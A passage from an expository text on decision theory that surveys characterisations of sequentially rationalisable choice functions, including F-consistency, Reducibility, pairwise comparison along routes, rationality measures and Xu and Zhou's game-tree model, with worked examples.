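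The search grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options form 45 pairs, which gives 2⁴⁵ candidates, or about 35 trillion, before any shortcuts. Manzini and Mariotti also proved a recursive result that would extend the test to longer lists two rationales at a time. To use it, they needed a test for shorter lists that may leave more than one option, and they had such a test only for a single rationale. They left the general case open.

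### F-consistency

Apesteguia and Ballester (2008), in *A Characterization of Sequential Rationalizability*, solved the problem for asymmetric rationales in lists of any length. Their condition uses what they call a filter, a family of menus that includes every non-empty subset of each of its menus and has at least one menu with two or more options. For example, the family of all menus is a filter, and so is the family of menus that do not contain both 2 and 3.

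A choice function satisfies F-consistency if every filter has a preselection rule, which keeps at least one option from each menu in the filter and meets four requirements:

- it removes something from at least one menu;
- an option that it keeps in a menu, it also keeps in every smaller menu containing that option;
- an option that it keeps in every pair with another member of a menu, it also keeps in the menu;
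- the choice from what it keeps is the same as the choice from the original menu.

Under the second and third requirements, whether the rule removes an option from a menu depends only on whether it removes that option in pairs, so the rule works like a single rationale. F-consistency is therefore the condition that, in any filter, one rationale can remove something without changing any choice.

If a list of rationales generates c, the condition must hold, because the first rationale on the list that ranks any pair in the filter provides the rule. For the converse, Apesteguia and Ballester build the list. They start with all menus, take the rule that F-consistency provides, and read the first rationale off how that rule treats pairs. The menus that the rule leaves untouched form a smaller family, and applying F-consistency to this family gives the second rationale, and so on. The family shrinks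 every time, so eventually only one-option menus remain. The list has then reduced every menu to a single option, which is the one c chooses, since no step changed any choice.

### Reducibility, or one comparison at a time

In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) look for a single comparison at each step instead of a whole rationale. T \ {y} denotes the menu T without y.

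A choice function c satisfies **reducibility** if, for every non-empty collection C of menus, some menu in C contains options x and y such that c(T) = c(T \ {y}) whenever T and T \ {y} are both in C and T contains x.

Collections that contain only one-option menus do not count. When the condition holds for x and y, Manzini and Mariotti say that x makes y irrelevant in C. The option x need not be chosen. A diner might ignore steak tartare in any restaurant that also serves pizza, because the pizza suggests an unsophisticated kitchen, and then order something else. Under rational choice, every rejected option is irrelevant everywhere. Reducibility requires only one irrelevant option, and only in the menus that contain x. Giarlotta and colleagues omit the restriction to menus that contain x when they summarise the condition, but without it even the three-option cycle would fail the condition.

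For a finite set of options, a choice function on all menus satisfies Reducibility exactly when it is sequentially rationalisable. The Weak WARP example shows how the proof works. It starts with 11 menus of two or more options. We look for a pair x, y such that dropping y from any menu containing both leaves the choice unchanged. The pair 3, 4 doesn't work, because dropping 4 from {1, 3, 4} changes the choice from 3 to 1. The pair 2, 3 works, so we record "2 eliminates 3", set aside every menu that contains both, and look for the next pair among the remaining menus.

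| Step | Comparison | Menus set aside | Menus left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 eliminates 3 | {2,3}, {1,2,3}, {2,3,4}, {1,2,3,4} | 7 |
| 2 | 2 eliminates 4 | {2,4}, {1,2,4} | 5 |
| 3 | 1 eliminates 2 | {1,2} | 4 |
| 4 | 4 eliminates 1 | {1,4}, {1,3,4} | 2 |
| 5 | 3 eliminates 4 | {3,4} | 1 |
| 6 | 1 eliminates 3 | {1,3} | 0 |

Applied in this order, the six comparisons generate all the choices. Apesteguia and Ballester call such an ordering of pairs a route. For the middle type, no comparison can come first, because dropping 2 or 3 from the full set changes the choice from 2 to 1, and dropping 1 from either pair that contains it changes the choice from that pair.

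To cover asymmetric rationales, Manzini and Mariotti weaken the condition.

**Weak Reducibility.** For every non-empty collection C of menus, there is a set of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the following property. For any menu T in C, let T′ be what remains after removing every yᵢ whose partner xᵢ is in T. If T′ is also in C, the choice from T′ is the same as the choice from T.

Options may be irrelevant as a group even when we could not drop them one by one. In the published definition, all the pairs come from a single menu in C, but in the proof and the worked example they come from several menus. The version above follows the proof.

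### Do these conditions only restate the model?

Expansion and Weak WARP each concern a few menus at a time, and we could explain either without mentioning rationales. F-consistency and Reducibility are harder to separate from the procedure. Both require that a next step be possible at every stage of the elimination, which is very close to requiring that a list of steps exists. Manzini and Mariotti describe Reducibility similarly, as a condition that identifies which pair the person compares next. They find it plausible but decline to defend it as a compelling principle in its own right.

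Such a theorem arguably teaches us little about what sequential choice looks like from outside. Always Chosen is more informative in that respect, although it is only a necessary condition. But Reducibility is a much better test than searching through lists of rationales. Since it applies to every collection of menus, we never need to undo an earlier step. If c is sequentially rationalisable, a suitable pair exists at each step whichever pairs we picked before, so if we get stuck, no list of acyclic rationales generates c. With ten options, the procedure takes at most 45 steps, though each may involve checking about a thousand menus.

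### Criteria that ignore small differences

In 1969, Amos Tversky proposed a model in which people consider criteria in order and ignore small differences on each. Someone choosing a home may look at price first, for example, but would be foolish to give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars. On each criterion, every option has a score f, and x ranks above y only if f(x) exceeds f(y) by more than a fixed threshold. Such a ranking is a semiorder, and a sequence of them is a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky applied the idea to pairs, and Manzini and Mariotti extend it to larger menus by eliminating options one criterion at a time, as in the general model.

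Suppose a house buyer first rules out any house that costs over $10,000 more than another available house, then takes the best one left. House 2 costs $300,000, house 1 costs $308,000 and is better, and house 3 costs $316,000 and is better still. She picks 1 over 2 and 3 over 1 on quality, but 2 over 3 on price. From all three, she rules out 3 on price and then picks 1 over 2 on quality, so this is another example of the cycle type.

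Manzini and Mariotti prove that, for a finite set of options, lexicographic semiorders generate every sequentially rationalisable choice function, although Tversky thought the approach was "likely to be too restrictive in many contexts". Their result holds even if each criterion can only sort options into good, neutral and bad, with good options eliminating bad ones and neutral options unaffected. With Michael Mandler, they found that a person who goes through a checklist of yes-or-no properties chooses as if she were maximising a utility function. Allowing "neither" as a third answer extends the checklist model to every sequentially rationalisable choice function.

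We can split any acyclic rationale into single comparisons, as Apesteguia and Ballester show. Take a rationale with 1 ≻ 2 and 2 ≻ 3, which reduces {1, 2, 3} to {1} in one stage. We get the same result by applying 2 ≻ 3 first and 1 ≻ 2 second. In the opposite order, 2 would be gone before it could eliminate 3. Any acyclic relation on a finite set has a comparison whose loser eliminates nothing. We apply that comparison first, remove it from the relation, and repeat with the rest.

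A single comparison is transitive, a semiorder, and part of a linear order. Requiring rationales to have any of these properties therefore excludes no sequentially rationalisable choice function, as long as the list of rationales can be made longer. If the list is limited to two, such requirements do exclude some functions. For example, Au and Kawai's transitive rationales cannot generate every rational shortlist method. Akgün and Gerasimou therefore treat two-stage choice as three nested models, in which the rationales are asymmetric, acyclic, or both asymmetric and transitive.

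Splitting also fails if there are infinitely many options. Let the options be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first rationale ranks each number above the next one, and the second ranks j above i whenever j is at least i + 2. From {1, 2, 3}, the first rationale leaves only 1, but from {1, 3} the choice is 3. The same pattern holds for any three consecutive numbers, and since the chain has no end, the splitting has no starting point. Manzini and Mariotti prove that no lexicographic semiorder can generate these choices.

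### Rationales that contain a cycle

A cycle has no end either, so we cannot split it this way. Whether this matters depends on the cycle's position in the list.

It cannot come in the first rationale, which would then leave some menu empty.

The last rationale can contain a cycle, but the cycle is harmless. Suppose x and y both reach the last stage from some menu. No earlier rationale ranks them, or one would have eliminated the other. The last rationale must therefore rank them, since otherwise both would survive from {x, y}. So the winner directly outranks every other option at that stage. We can apply the last rationale's comparisons one at a time and in any order, because none removes the winner and comparisons with the winner remove whatever else is left.

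With two rationales, only the second can contain a cycle. Apesteguia and Ballester conclude that every rational shortlist method is sequentially rationalisable with acyclic rationales. If a method needs a cyclic second rationale, a longer list of acyclic rationales gives the same choices.

A cycle in the middle of the list is another matter. Apesteguia and Ballester prove this with six options and four rationales. The first rationale contains only 1 ≻₁ 2. The second is a ring:

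1 ≻₂ 3 ≻₂ 4 ≻₂ 2 ≻₂ 5 ≻₂ 6 ≻₂ 1.

The first stage eliminates 2 from every menu that also contains 1, so the whole ring never reaches the second stage. The third and fourth rationales determine the choice from the remaining eight pairs.

No list of acyclic rationales can generate the same choices. If one did, we could split it into single comparisons. In the first comparison that is not between 1 and 2, some alternative a eliminates another, b. No earlier comparison can affect a menu that lacks 1 or 2, so removing b from such a menu could not change the choice if a is there. Apesteguia and Ballester find a menu that contradicts this for each of the 14 pairs other than 1 and 2.

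From {2, 3, 4, 6}, 3 eliminates 4 (by 3 ≻₂ 4) at the same stage as 4 eliminates 2, and then 6 beats 3 at the third stage. Without 4, 2 would survive and win, so 3 cannot eliminate 4 before 4 eliminates 2. By the same reasoning, 4 cannot eliminate 2 before 2 eliminates 5, and so on around the ring. Pairs outside the ring cannot go first either. For example, 1 beats 5, but 5 wins from {1, 3, 4, 5, 6}.

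Manzini and Mariotti run their procedure on these choices. The only possible first comparison is 1 ≻ 2. After that, no single comparison can come next, so Reducibility fails, but the six comparisons in the ring can come next as a group, as Weak Reducibility allows. The procedure then recovers the third and fourth rationales exactly.

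## Apesteguia and Ballester's procedure of comparing pairs along a route

We can describe sequential choice without mentioning criteria, because every acyclic rationale splits into single comparisons. In *Choice by sequential procedures*, Apesteguia and Ballester describe a person who compares two of the available options, rejects the one she likes less, and repeats this with the remaining options until only one is left. She compares the pairs in the same order whatever the menu. The order may come from experience, from how the options look, or from her being more used to some comparisons than to others.

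Eye-tracking research gives this picture some support. *Gradual pairwise comparison and stochastic choice* (Dutta, 2020) reports that studies since Russo and Rosen's in 1975 have found that people choosing among several options mostly make a sequence of pairwise comparisons.

### Choosing along a route

A **route** is a linear order over all pairs of options in X. Given a menu A, find the first pair on the route whose members are both in A. Write l(A) for the loser of that pair, the one that c does not pick when the menu is the pair alone. A choice function c fits the route if

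c(A) = c(A \ {l(A)})

for every menu A with at least two options. In other words, removing the loser of the first available pair never changes the choice.

Applying this equation repeatedly gives the procedure. Someone with m options makes m − 1 comparisons and chooses the option that remains. One pass down the route is enough, because if she skips a pair with a missing member, that member will still be missing later.

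The decision maker's choices depend on the route and on the winner of each pair. Any route with any set of pairwise winners leaves exactly one option, because each comparison removes one, whereas a badly chosen list of rationales can leave several options or none. In slides from 2009, Apesteguia and Ballester describe the model as combining a fully consistent part, which selects the pair to look at, with a part that may be irrational, which chooses from that pair.

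With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and a route can put the pairs in any order. Three options give three pairs and six routes. Four options give six pairs and 720 routes, and five give ten pairs and 3,628,800 routes.

Apesteguia and Ballester's first example is a cycle. The decision maker picks 2 from {1, 2}, 3 from {2, 3}, and 1 from both {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Every route gives the observed choices from the pairs, so only the choice from {1, 2, 3} can rule a route out.

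| First pair on the route | Rejected | Remaining menu | Choice from {1, 2, 3} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {2, 3} | 2 | {1, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | {2, 3} | 3 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | {1, 2} | 2 |

Only two of the six routes fit, the ones that start with {2, 3}. Option 1 loses to 2, so 3 has to remove 2 before 1 and 2 are compared. The order of the other two pairs doesn't matter, because only {1, 3} can still be compared once 2 is gone.

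The table also shows how much control the person who sets the route has over the choice. A salesperson who wants this customer to buy 3 should ask her to compare 1 with 2 first. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest that economists study this kind of manipulation in marketing and between principals and agents.

### When the order makes no difference

Apesteguia and Ballester's first theorem is that a choice function fits every route exactly when it is rational.

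If c is rational, any route generates it, because the best option on the menu never loses a comparison and so is never removed.

For the converse, suppose that c fits every route but that its pairwise choices contain a cycle, in which x₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃, and so on until xₖ beats x₁. Consider the menu {x₁, …, xₖ} and a route that starts with {xₖ₋₁, xₖ}, then {xₖ₋₂, xₖ₋₁}, and so on down to {x₁, x₂}. The first comparison removes xₖ, the second removes xₖ₋₁, and eventually only x₁ remains. But a route that starts with {xₖ, x₁} removes x₁ at once, so c cannot fit both routes, which is a contradiction. The pairwise choices therefore contain no cycle and form a linear order. In each menu, the top option under that order never loses a comparison, so c picks it.

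Any route and its reverse are enough to establish the same conclusion. In a cycle of three options, each possible first pair leads to a different choice, as in the table. The first of the three pairs on the original route is the last on the reversed one, so the two routes give different choices. A choice function that fits both routes therefore has no cycle of three.

It then has no cycle of more than three members either. Suppose a shortest cycle x₁, x₂, x₃, … has more than three members. If x₃ beats x₁, then x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a cycle of three. If x₁ beats x₃, we can leave out x₂ and get a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption that the original cycle was a shortest one.

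Apesteguia and Ballester propose using routes to help people choose more consistently. Someone who works through the same menu along several routes may notice that her answer depends on the route and reconsider some of her comparisons. If her pairwise choices contain a cycle, following a single route forwards and backwards will give her different answers from at least one menu of three options.

### When one route is enough

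At the other extreme, a choice function fits at least one route exactly when it is sequentially rationalisable by acyclic rationales. In a February 2012 draft of the paper, Apesteguia and Ballester give the same proofs and call the two conditions Strong and Weak Route Consistency.

To get from rationales to a route, start with a list of acyclic rationales that generates c.

1. If an earlier rationale already ranks a pair, delete any later ranking of that pair. The two options can never reach the later stage together, so the deletion has no effect.
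2. Split each remaining rationale into single comparisons as before, always putting first one whose loser eliminates nothing. If both options are present, the loser would have gone at this stage anyway, and removing it early saves no other option.

Every pair now appears exactly once. If a pair were missing, both of its members would survive when the menu was that pair. The order of the comparisons is therefore a route. Starting from a menu A, the procedure removes nothing until it reaches the first pair on the route that lies in A, and then it removes the loser of that pair. After that, it runs exactly as it would have from A without the loser, so c fits the route.

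The arbitrator who first discards dominated allocations and then picks the fairest one is an example. Her first rationale is 2 ≻ 3, and her second is 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2. The second ranks 3 above 2, but the first rationale already ranks that pair, so we delete the comparison from the second. This leaves 3 ≻ 1 and 1 ≻ 2. Option 2 eliminates nothing in these remaining comparisons, so 1 ≻ 2 goes before 3 ≻ 1. The route is therefore {2, 3}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}. From the full set, it removes 3 and then 2, which leaves 1, the arbitrator's choice.

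The converse is easier to prove. If a route fits c, each pair on it defines a rationale whose only comparison ranks the winner above the loser. A rationale with one comparison cannot contain a cycle. Applying these rationales in order is the same as making one pass down the route, so they generate c.

The theorem depends on the rationales being acyclic. A list of asymmetric rationales generates the six-option choice function whose second rationale contains a cycle, but no route generates it.

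Apesteguia and Ballester also find models between the two extremes. Xu and Zhou's game-tree model corresponds to choices that fit every route respecting some nested grouping of the options by similarity, and a model of status quo bias corresponds to groupings centred on one option.

### What no route can produce

Routes, like lists of criteria, exclude the middle and bottom types because nothing can eliminate an option that beats all the others.

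The argument extends to menus in which no option beats all the others. The **top cycle** of a menu is its smallest non-empty subset whose members each beat every option outside it. A smallest one always exists because, if two such subsets each had an option the other lacked, those two options would have to beat each other, which is impossible. Brandt and Lederer define the top cycle for majority votes through chains of comparisons in *Characterizing the top cycle via strategyproofness*. Here, an option belongs to the top cycle exactly when a chain of pairwise wins leads from it to every other option on the menu.

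If c fits a route, then c(A) lies in the top cycle of A. A member of the top cycle can lose only to another member, which remains after the comparison. So at least one member always remains, and the last alternative left must be a member.

The choice from a menu is the same as the choice from its top cycle alone, because options outside the top cycle never eliminate a member and so do not affect which members are compared with each other or which of them win. For example, suppose 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle and each beats 4. The top cycle of the full set is {1, 2, 3}, so 4 cannot win. Adding 4 also cannot move the choice from 1 to 2, although both are in the top cycle.

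Some choice rules return every member of the top cycle. Ehlers and Sprumont (2008), in *Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules*, characterise these rules using a weaker version of WARP, under which a person who selects x and rejects y in one menu never selects y and rejects x in another. A route picks only one member from each top cycle.

For a single menu, a suitable route can select any member x of the top cycle. Chains of wins lead from x to every other option, so we can arrange the options in a tree with x at the root, in which each option beats those directly below it. If the route compares these pairs from the ends of the branches towards the root, each option eliminates the ones below it until only x remains.

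But one route has to serve every menu at once, so choosing from the top cycle is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. These are the pairwise choices from the earlier example that violated Weak WARP. Now let the choices from larger menus be:

- 1 from {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4};
- 2 from {2, 3, 4};
- 3 from {1, 2, 3, 4}.

Each choice lies in the top cycle of its menu. In the full set, 3 beats 4, 4 beats 1 and 1 beats 2, so a chain of wins leads from 3 to every other option. However, no route produces these choices. Since 3 is chosen from the full set, the first comparison there must remove 1, 2 or 4, and 3 must then be the choice from the three options that remain. But the choice is 2 when 1 is removed, and 1 when either 2 or 4 is removed.

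With the same pairwise choices, we can work out what a route would have to do.

| First pair on the route | Rejected | The choice from all four is then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} | 2 | the choice from {1, 3, 4} |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 3 | the choice from {1, 2, 4} |
| {2, 4} or {3, 4} | 4 | 1, the choice from {1, 2, 3} |
| {1, 4} | 1 | 2, the choice from {2, 3, 4} |

Option 3 can win from all four options only if the route starts with {1, 2} and 3 also wins from {1, 3, 4}. Starting with {1, 2} also eliminates 2 from {1, 2, 4}, and 4 then beats 1. So anyone who follows a route and picks 3 from the full set must pick 3 from {1, 3, 4} and 4 from {1, 2, 4}. The top-cycle condition does not require these connections between menus. It allows 36 choice functions with these pairwise choices, and routes generate 12 of them.

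### Counting the routes that fit

A rational choice function fits every route, but some others fit only a few. Apesteguia and Ballester therefore suggest measuring how rational a person is by how many routes fit her choices and which ones. The more routes fit, the less her choices depend on the order in which she compares things, and the more rational she seems.

On three options, the number of routes a choice function fits orders the types sensibly. Rational functions fit all six routes, the cycle type fits two, and the middle and bottom types fit none. Kalai and colleagues count rankings instead, a measure that *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) describes as a degree of rationality. Their count does not separate the three irrational types, because each requires two rankings.

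On larger sets of options, either all routes fit a choice function or at most a third do. An irrational choice function that fits some route has a cycle of three options, and every route that fits must compare one particular pair of those three before the other two pairs. Exactly a third of all routes do this, so a person scores at most a third even if their choices contain only one small cycle among a hundred options.

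The number of routes that fit a person's choices can also fall to zero after a single departure from her ranking. Suppose someone ranks ten options and follows her ranking in all but one of 1,013 menus, taking the second-best option from the full set. Her pairwise choices contain no cycle, so she would choose the best option from every menu whatever route she followed. No route therefore fits her choices. The same would be true if she had taken the worst option from the full set.

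Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose an index that accounts for how bad a choice is. For a given ranking, they count the available options that rank above the chosen one. They call these swaps, because each would have to change places with the chosen option to make the choice consistent with the ranking. They add up the swaps, weighting each observation by its frequency, and use the ranking with the lowest total. In the example with ten options, choosing the second-best counts as one swap and choosing the worst as nine.

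A simpler measure, due to Houtman and Maks, is the smallest number of choices we would have to change to make the person rational. It treats those two slips alike, but it does show that only one choice is wrong.

The number of routes can rank people in the opposite order from both of these measures. Suppose Carla and Dan both make the pairwise choices from the four-option example. Carla follows the ranking 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 in every menu except {1, 4}, from which she picks 4. Dan uses the same ranking but first rejects 1 whenever 4 is available. He therefore picks 2 from {1, 2, 4} and from the full set, 3 from {1, 3, 4}, and 4 from {1, 4}.

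| Measure | Carla | Dan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routes that fit, out of 720 | 96 | 144 |
| Choices to change | 1 | 3 |
| Total swaps | 1 | 4 |

For Dan, the ranking 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 1 fits every choice except those from {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. No ranking fits more of his choices or requires fewer than four swaps.

More routes fit Dan because his choices restrict the order of comparisons less. He has to compare 1 with 4 before comparing either with anything else. Carla has to eliminate 4 before comparing it with 1, and she does this by comparing 4 with 2 or 3, depending on the menu. So {2, 4} has to come before {1, 2} and {1, 4}, and {3, 4} has to come before {1, 3} and {1, 4}. The number of routes measures how sensitive a person's choices are to the order of comparisons, which is different from how far those choices are from maximising a ranking.

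There is a practical obstacle too. Ten options allow about 10⁵⁶ routes, so nobody could test them one at a time.

It is also unclear what a large number of fitting routes means. Apesteguia and Ballester interpret them as routes the person might contemplate, but they note that she may be following just one, which her choices don't identify. In that case, the count measures how uncertain the observer is about her route. Akgün and Gerasimou take this view of other models of bounded rationality, where thousands of different explanations can fit the same person's choices. They warn that "perfect fit may come at the cost of poor identification". The problem is worst for a rational person, because every route fits her choices and an observer learns nothing about the order in which she compares options.

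Dutta shows that the order of comparisons can become visible in a person's choices if she sometimes stops early. In Dutta's model, she has a consistent ranking and makes the easier comparisons first, but tiredness or lack of time may interrupt her. She then picks at random, with equal odds, from the options she has not yet rejected. Suppose she ranks lotteries a ≻ b ≻ c and finds a and b the easiest pair to compare, followed by a and c.

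- From {b, c}, she completes the comparison a third of the time and otherwise picks at random. She chooses b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3.
- From {a, b, c}, she always gets as far as rejecting b. She then goes on to compare a with c a fifth of the time and otherwise picks one of them at random. She chooses a with probability 3/5 and c with probability 2/5.

Adding *a* to the menu makes her more likely to choose *c*, her least preferred lottery, because the easy comparison removes *b* but not *c*. Several orders of comparison may fit the same probabilities, but Dutta identifies which comparisons must come before others in every such order.

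## Xu and Zhou's game trees

The market-entry tree shows that players with consistent rankings can together produce a cycle. Xu and Zhou (2007), in *Rationalizability of choice functions by game trees*, worked out which choice functions backward induction can generate when we know neither the tree nor the players' preferences. Like a route, a tree fixes the order of elimination for all menus at once, but it allows fewer orders.

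### The model

Each option in X sits at exactly one end point of a finite tree, and each decision node i has a linear order ≻ᵢ over X. For each menu, we prune the tree and solve it backwards, as in the market-entry example. Let vᵢ(A) be the option that emerges at node i when the menu is A, and suppose that the node's two branches lead to j and k. Then

vᵢ(A) = whichever of vⱼ(A) and vₖ(A) ranks higher under ≻ᵢ,

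or simply the result from one branch if the other offers nothing on the menu. The choice c(A) is the option that emerges at the root.

Xu and Zhou allow more than two branches at a node, but Apesteguia and Ballester point out that this adds nothing. A player who picks the best of three branches makes the same choice by picking the better of two and then comparing it with the third, using the same ranking at both nodes.

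Since each option has only one end point, the paths to any two options x and y separate at a single node. Backward induction can compare x and y only at that node, so x beats y exactly when the preference there ranks x above y. The pairwise choices therefore determine every comparison that backward induction uses, and we only have to find the shape of the tree. This argument fails if an option can appear at several end points.

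An option that beats all the others wins every comparison on its way to the root, so trees, like routes, never generate the middle or bottom type.

### Several players or one divided person

Bossert and Sprumont interpret such models as theories of collective choice. An observer sees how the outcome of a game changes with the feasible options, but does not see the players' preferences. In earlier work by Indrajit Ray and Lin Zhou, the observer knew the tree and which player moved at each node. Xu and Zhou do not assume the observer knows either, and they do not limit the number of players, so a different player may move at every node.

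Apesteguia and Ballester instead describe a single person whose "selves" are in conflict. Suppose a man can eat lunch at his desk (1) or walk to a café that sells cake (2) and salad (3). At his desk he ranks salad first, lunch at his desk second and cake last, but he knows he will want the cake once he is in the café. When all three options are available, he stays at his desk. If the café has no cake, he goes there for a salad. His pairwise choices form the same cycle as in the market-entry game, and his later self plays the role of the aggressive incumbent.

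### What a cycle reveals about the tree

If three options do not form a cycle, one of them beats the other two and wins whatever the shape of the tree. If they do form a cycle, the shape decides the winner. Apesteguia, Ballester and Masatlioglu (2012), in *A Foundation for Strategic Agenda Voting*, note that the winner is then the option that branches off alone. The other two are compared first, and that comparison eliminates the only option that could beat it.

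We can therefore use each cycle of three to identify which of its members branches off from the other two. This considerably narrows the search through the possible two-branch trees, of which there are 15 for four options and more than 34 million for ten.

In the earlier four-option choice function that violates Weak WARP, 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. The only cycles of three are {1, 2, 4}, from which 1 is chosen, and {1, 3, 4}, from which 3 is chosen. So 1 must branch off from 2 and 4, and 3 must branch off from 1 and 4. The only tree that meets both conditions is (3, (1, (2, 4))). Its root separates 3 from the rest, the next node separates 1 from 2 and 4, and the last separates 2 from 4.

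This tree generates all the choices. From {1, 3, 4}, for example, 4 beats 1 at the middle node and then loses to 3 at the root. Three players can therefore produce these choices, although two rationales cannot. A tree like this, which splits off one option at every node, amounts to running through a list.

### Xu and Zhou's theorem

As Giarlotta and colleagues state the theorem, a choice function is game-tree rationalisable exactly when it satisfies two conditions.

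**Weak separability.** Every menu A with at least two options splits into two non-empty parts B and D such that

c(S ∪ T) = c({c(S), c(T)})

for all non-empty S ⊆ B and T ⊆ D. In words, we can choose separately from each part and then choose between the two winners, and this still works after any options have become unavailable.

**Divergence consistency.** Write x ▷ {y, z} if the pairwise choices from x, y and z form a cycle and x wins from all three. For any x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, if x₁ ▷ {y₁, y₂} and y₁ ▷ {x₁, x₂}, then

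c({x₁, y₁}) = x₁ if and only if c({x₂, y₂}) = y₂.

In words, if x₁ branches off alone from the two y's and y₁ branches off alone from the two x's, then x₁ beats y₁ exactly when y₂ beats x₂.

Weak separability is easy to recognise in everyday decisions. Apesteguia and colleagues use almost the same condition, which they call Division Consistency, for voting rules. They describe a committee that chooses from one part of the alternatives, then from the other, and finally between the two selections. Divergence consistency is harder to motivate without thinking of a tree.

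### Building the tree from the root down

Weak separability gives the tree its shape by dividing X into two parts, which go below the two branches of the root. The same property divides each part that still has more than one option, and so on until every branch ends in a single option. At each node, an option from one side ranks above an option from the other if the choice function selects it from the pair.

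This tree gives the right choice from every menu, by induction on the number of options below a node. Let S and T be the members of the menu on the two sides of the root. If either is empty, the choice is made entirely on the other side. Otherwise, the smaller trees give c(S) and c(T), and the outcome at the root is the option chosen from that pair, which is c(S ∪ T) by weak separability.

In the Weak WARP example, the first split is B = {1, 2, 4} and D = {3}. We check this split by comparing two ways of choosing from each menu that contains 3 and at least two other options.

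| S | c(S) | Winner between c(S) and 3 | c(S ∪ {3}) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 4} | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| {2, 4} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 4} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree, so the split works. Splitting X into {1, 2} and {3, 4} would fail because, with S = {1} and T = {3, 4}, the winners are 1 and 3, and 1 beats 3, but the choice from {1, 3, 4} is 3.

Conversely, every tree satisfies weak separability. For any menu, the branches at the lowest node that has all the menu's members below it give the required split. One tree for X is therefore enough, even though the condition requires a split of every menu.

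However, the construction does not yet ensure that each node's relation is a linear order, as a player's preference must be. It defines the relation from the pairwise choices, which guarantees only that the relation is asymmetric, so it could still contain a cycle.

### What divergence consistency adds

When divergence consistency applies, the two cycles of three force the tree to pair the x's with each other and the y's with each other, as in ((x₁, x₂), (y₁, y₂)). All four comparisons between an x and a y then take place at the same node.

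Suppose x₁ beats y₁. Since x₁ forms a cycle with the two y's, y₁ must beat y₂ and y₂ must beat x₁. Since y₁ forms a cycle with the two x's, y₁ must beat x₂ and x₂ must beat x₁. The node where the x's meet the y's therefore has

y₂ ≻ x₁ ≻ y₁ ≻ x₂.

If its relation is a linear order, y₂ must also rank above x₂, so y₂ beats x₂, as the condition requires. If y₁ beats x₁ instead, every comparison is reversed, and x₂ beats y₂.

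In their 2008 working paper, Apesteguia and Ballester give an example that breaks this rule. In pairs, x₁ beats y₁, y₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats y₂, and y₂ beats x₁. Also, y₁ beats y₂ and x₂ beats x₁. The tree that pairs the x's and the y's reproduces all the choices from larger menus.

| Menu | Better x | Better y | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {x₁, x₂, y₁} | x₂ | y₁ | y₁ |
| {x₁, x₂, y₂} | x₂ | y₂ | x₂ |
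| {x₁, y₁, y₂} | x₁ | y₁ | x₁ |
| {x₂, y₁, y₂} | x₂ | y₁ | y₁ |
| {x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂} | x₂ | y₁ | y₁ |

But the order at the root would have to place x₁ above y₁, y₁ above x₂, x₂ above y₂ and y₂ above x₁, which is a cycle, so no linear order works. No other tree shape is possible, because x₁ wins from its cycle with the two y's and y₁ wins from its cycle with the two x's.

The circular relation causes no trouble when we solve the tree. Only one x and one y reach the root, so we always use the relation to compare exactly two options.

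### A committee at the root

Circular rankings are ordinary for a committee, though they would be odd for one person. Suppose three colleagues are choosing a meeting venue. Venues x₁ and x₂ are in one town, and y₁ and y₂ are in another. The colleagues vote first on the town and then on the venue, and each can foresee the result of the second vote.

| Member | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Ana | y₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ y₂ ≻ x₁ |
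| Bo | x₁ ≻ y₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ y₂ |
| Cal | x₂ ≻ y₂ ≻ x₁ ≻ y₁ |

Majority votes between pairs of venues give exactly the pairwise choices in the example. If all four venues are free, x₂ wins in the first town and y₁ in the second. Ana and Bo prefer y₁ to x₂, so the committee votes for the second town. If x₂ and y₂ are both fully booked, Bo and Cal vote for x₁ over y₁, so the committee meets at x₁.

David McGarvey showed in 1953 that majority voting can produce any pattern of pairwise wins, given suitable voters. Every choice function that satisfies weak separability could therefore come from a committee that votes by majority at each node of a tree, even if every member has a linear order. Divergence consistency matters only if we require a single consistent player to control each node. That requirement seems reasonable for the firms in the market-entry game, but much less so for a parliament.

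### Why cycles of four are enough

Divergence consistency concerns only four options at a time, although a node in a large tree could have a much longer cycle. The condition is still sufficient because of how options meet at a node.

The comparisons at a node are only between options on its left and options on its right, and every such pair has a winner. Any cycle among these comparisons must alternate between the two sides, so it has an even number of members, and at least four. Suppose a shortest cycle has six or more, and that in it a beats b, b beats c, and c beats d. Then a and d are on opposite sides, so one beats the other. If d beats a, these four options form a cycle. If a beats d, we can leave out b and c and still have a cycle. Either way there is a shorter cycle, so a shortest cycle must have exactly four members.

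So if a node has any cycle, it has a cycle of four. Divergence consistency excludes all of these, however the options on the same side compare with each other. Suppose x₁ beats y₁, y₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats y₂, and y₂ beats x₁. Each x beats one of the y's and loses to the other, so whichever y beats the other, exactly one of the x's forms a cycle of three with the two y's. By the same reasoning, exactly one of the y's forms a cycle of three with the two x's. Divergence consistency requires that if that x beats that y, the remaining y beats the remaining x. But in a cycle of four, if the x wins, the remaining x also beats the remaining y, as when x₁ beats y₁ and x₂ beats y₂.

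Under both conditions, every node has an acyclic relation, which we can extend to a linear order by ranking the remaining pairs. This completes the proof that the two conditions are sufficient.

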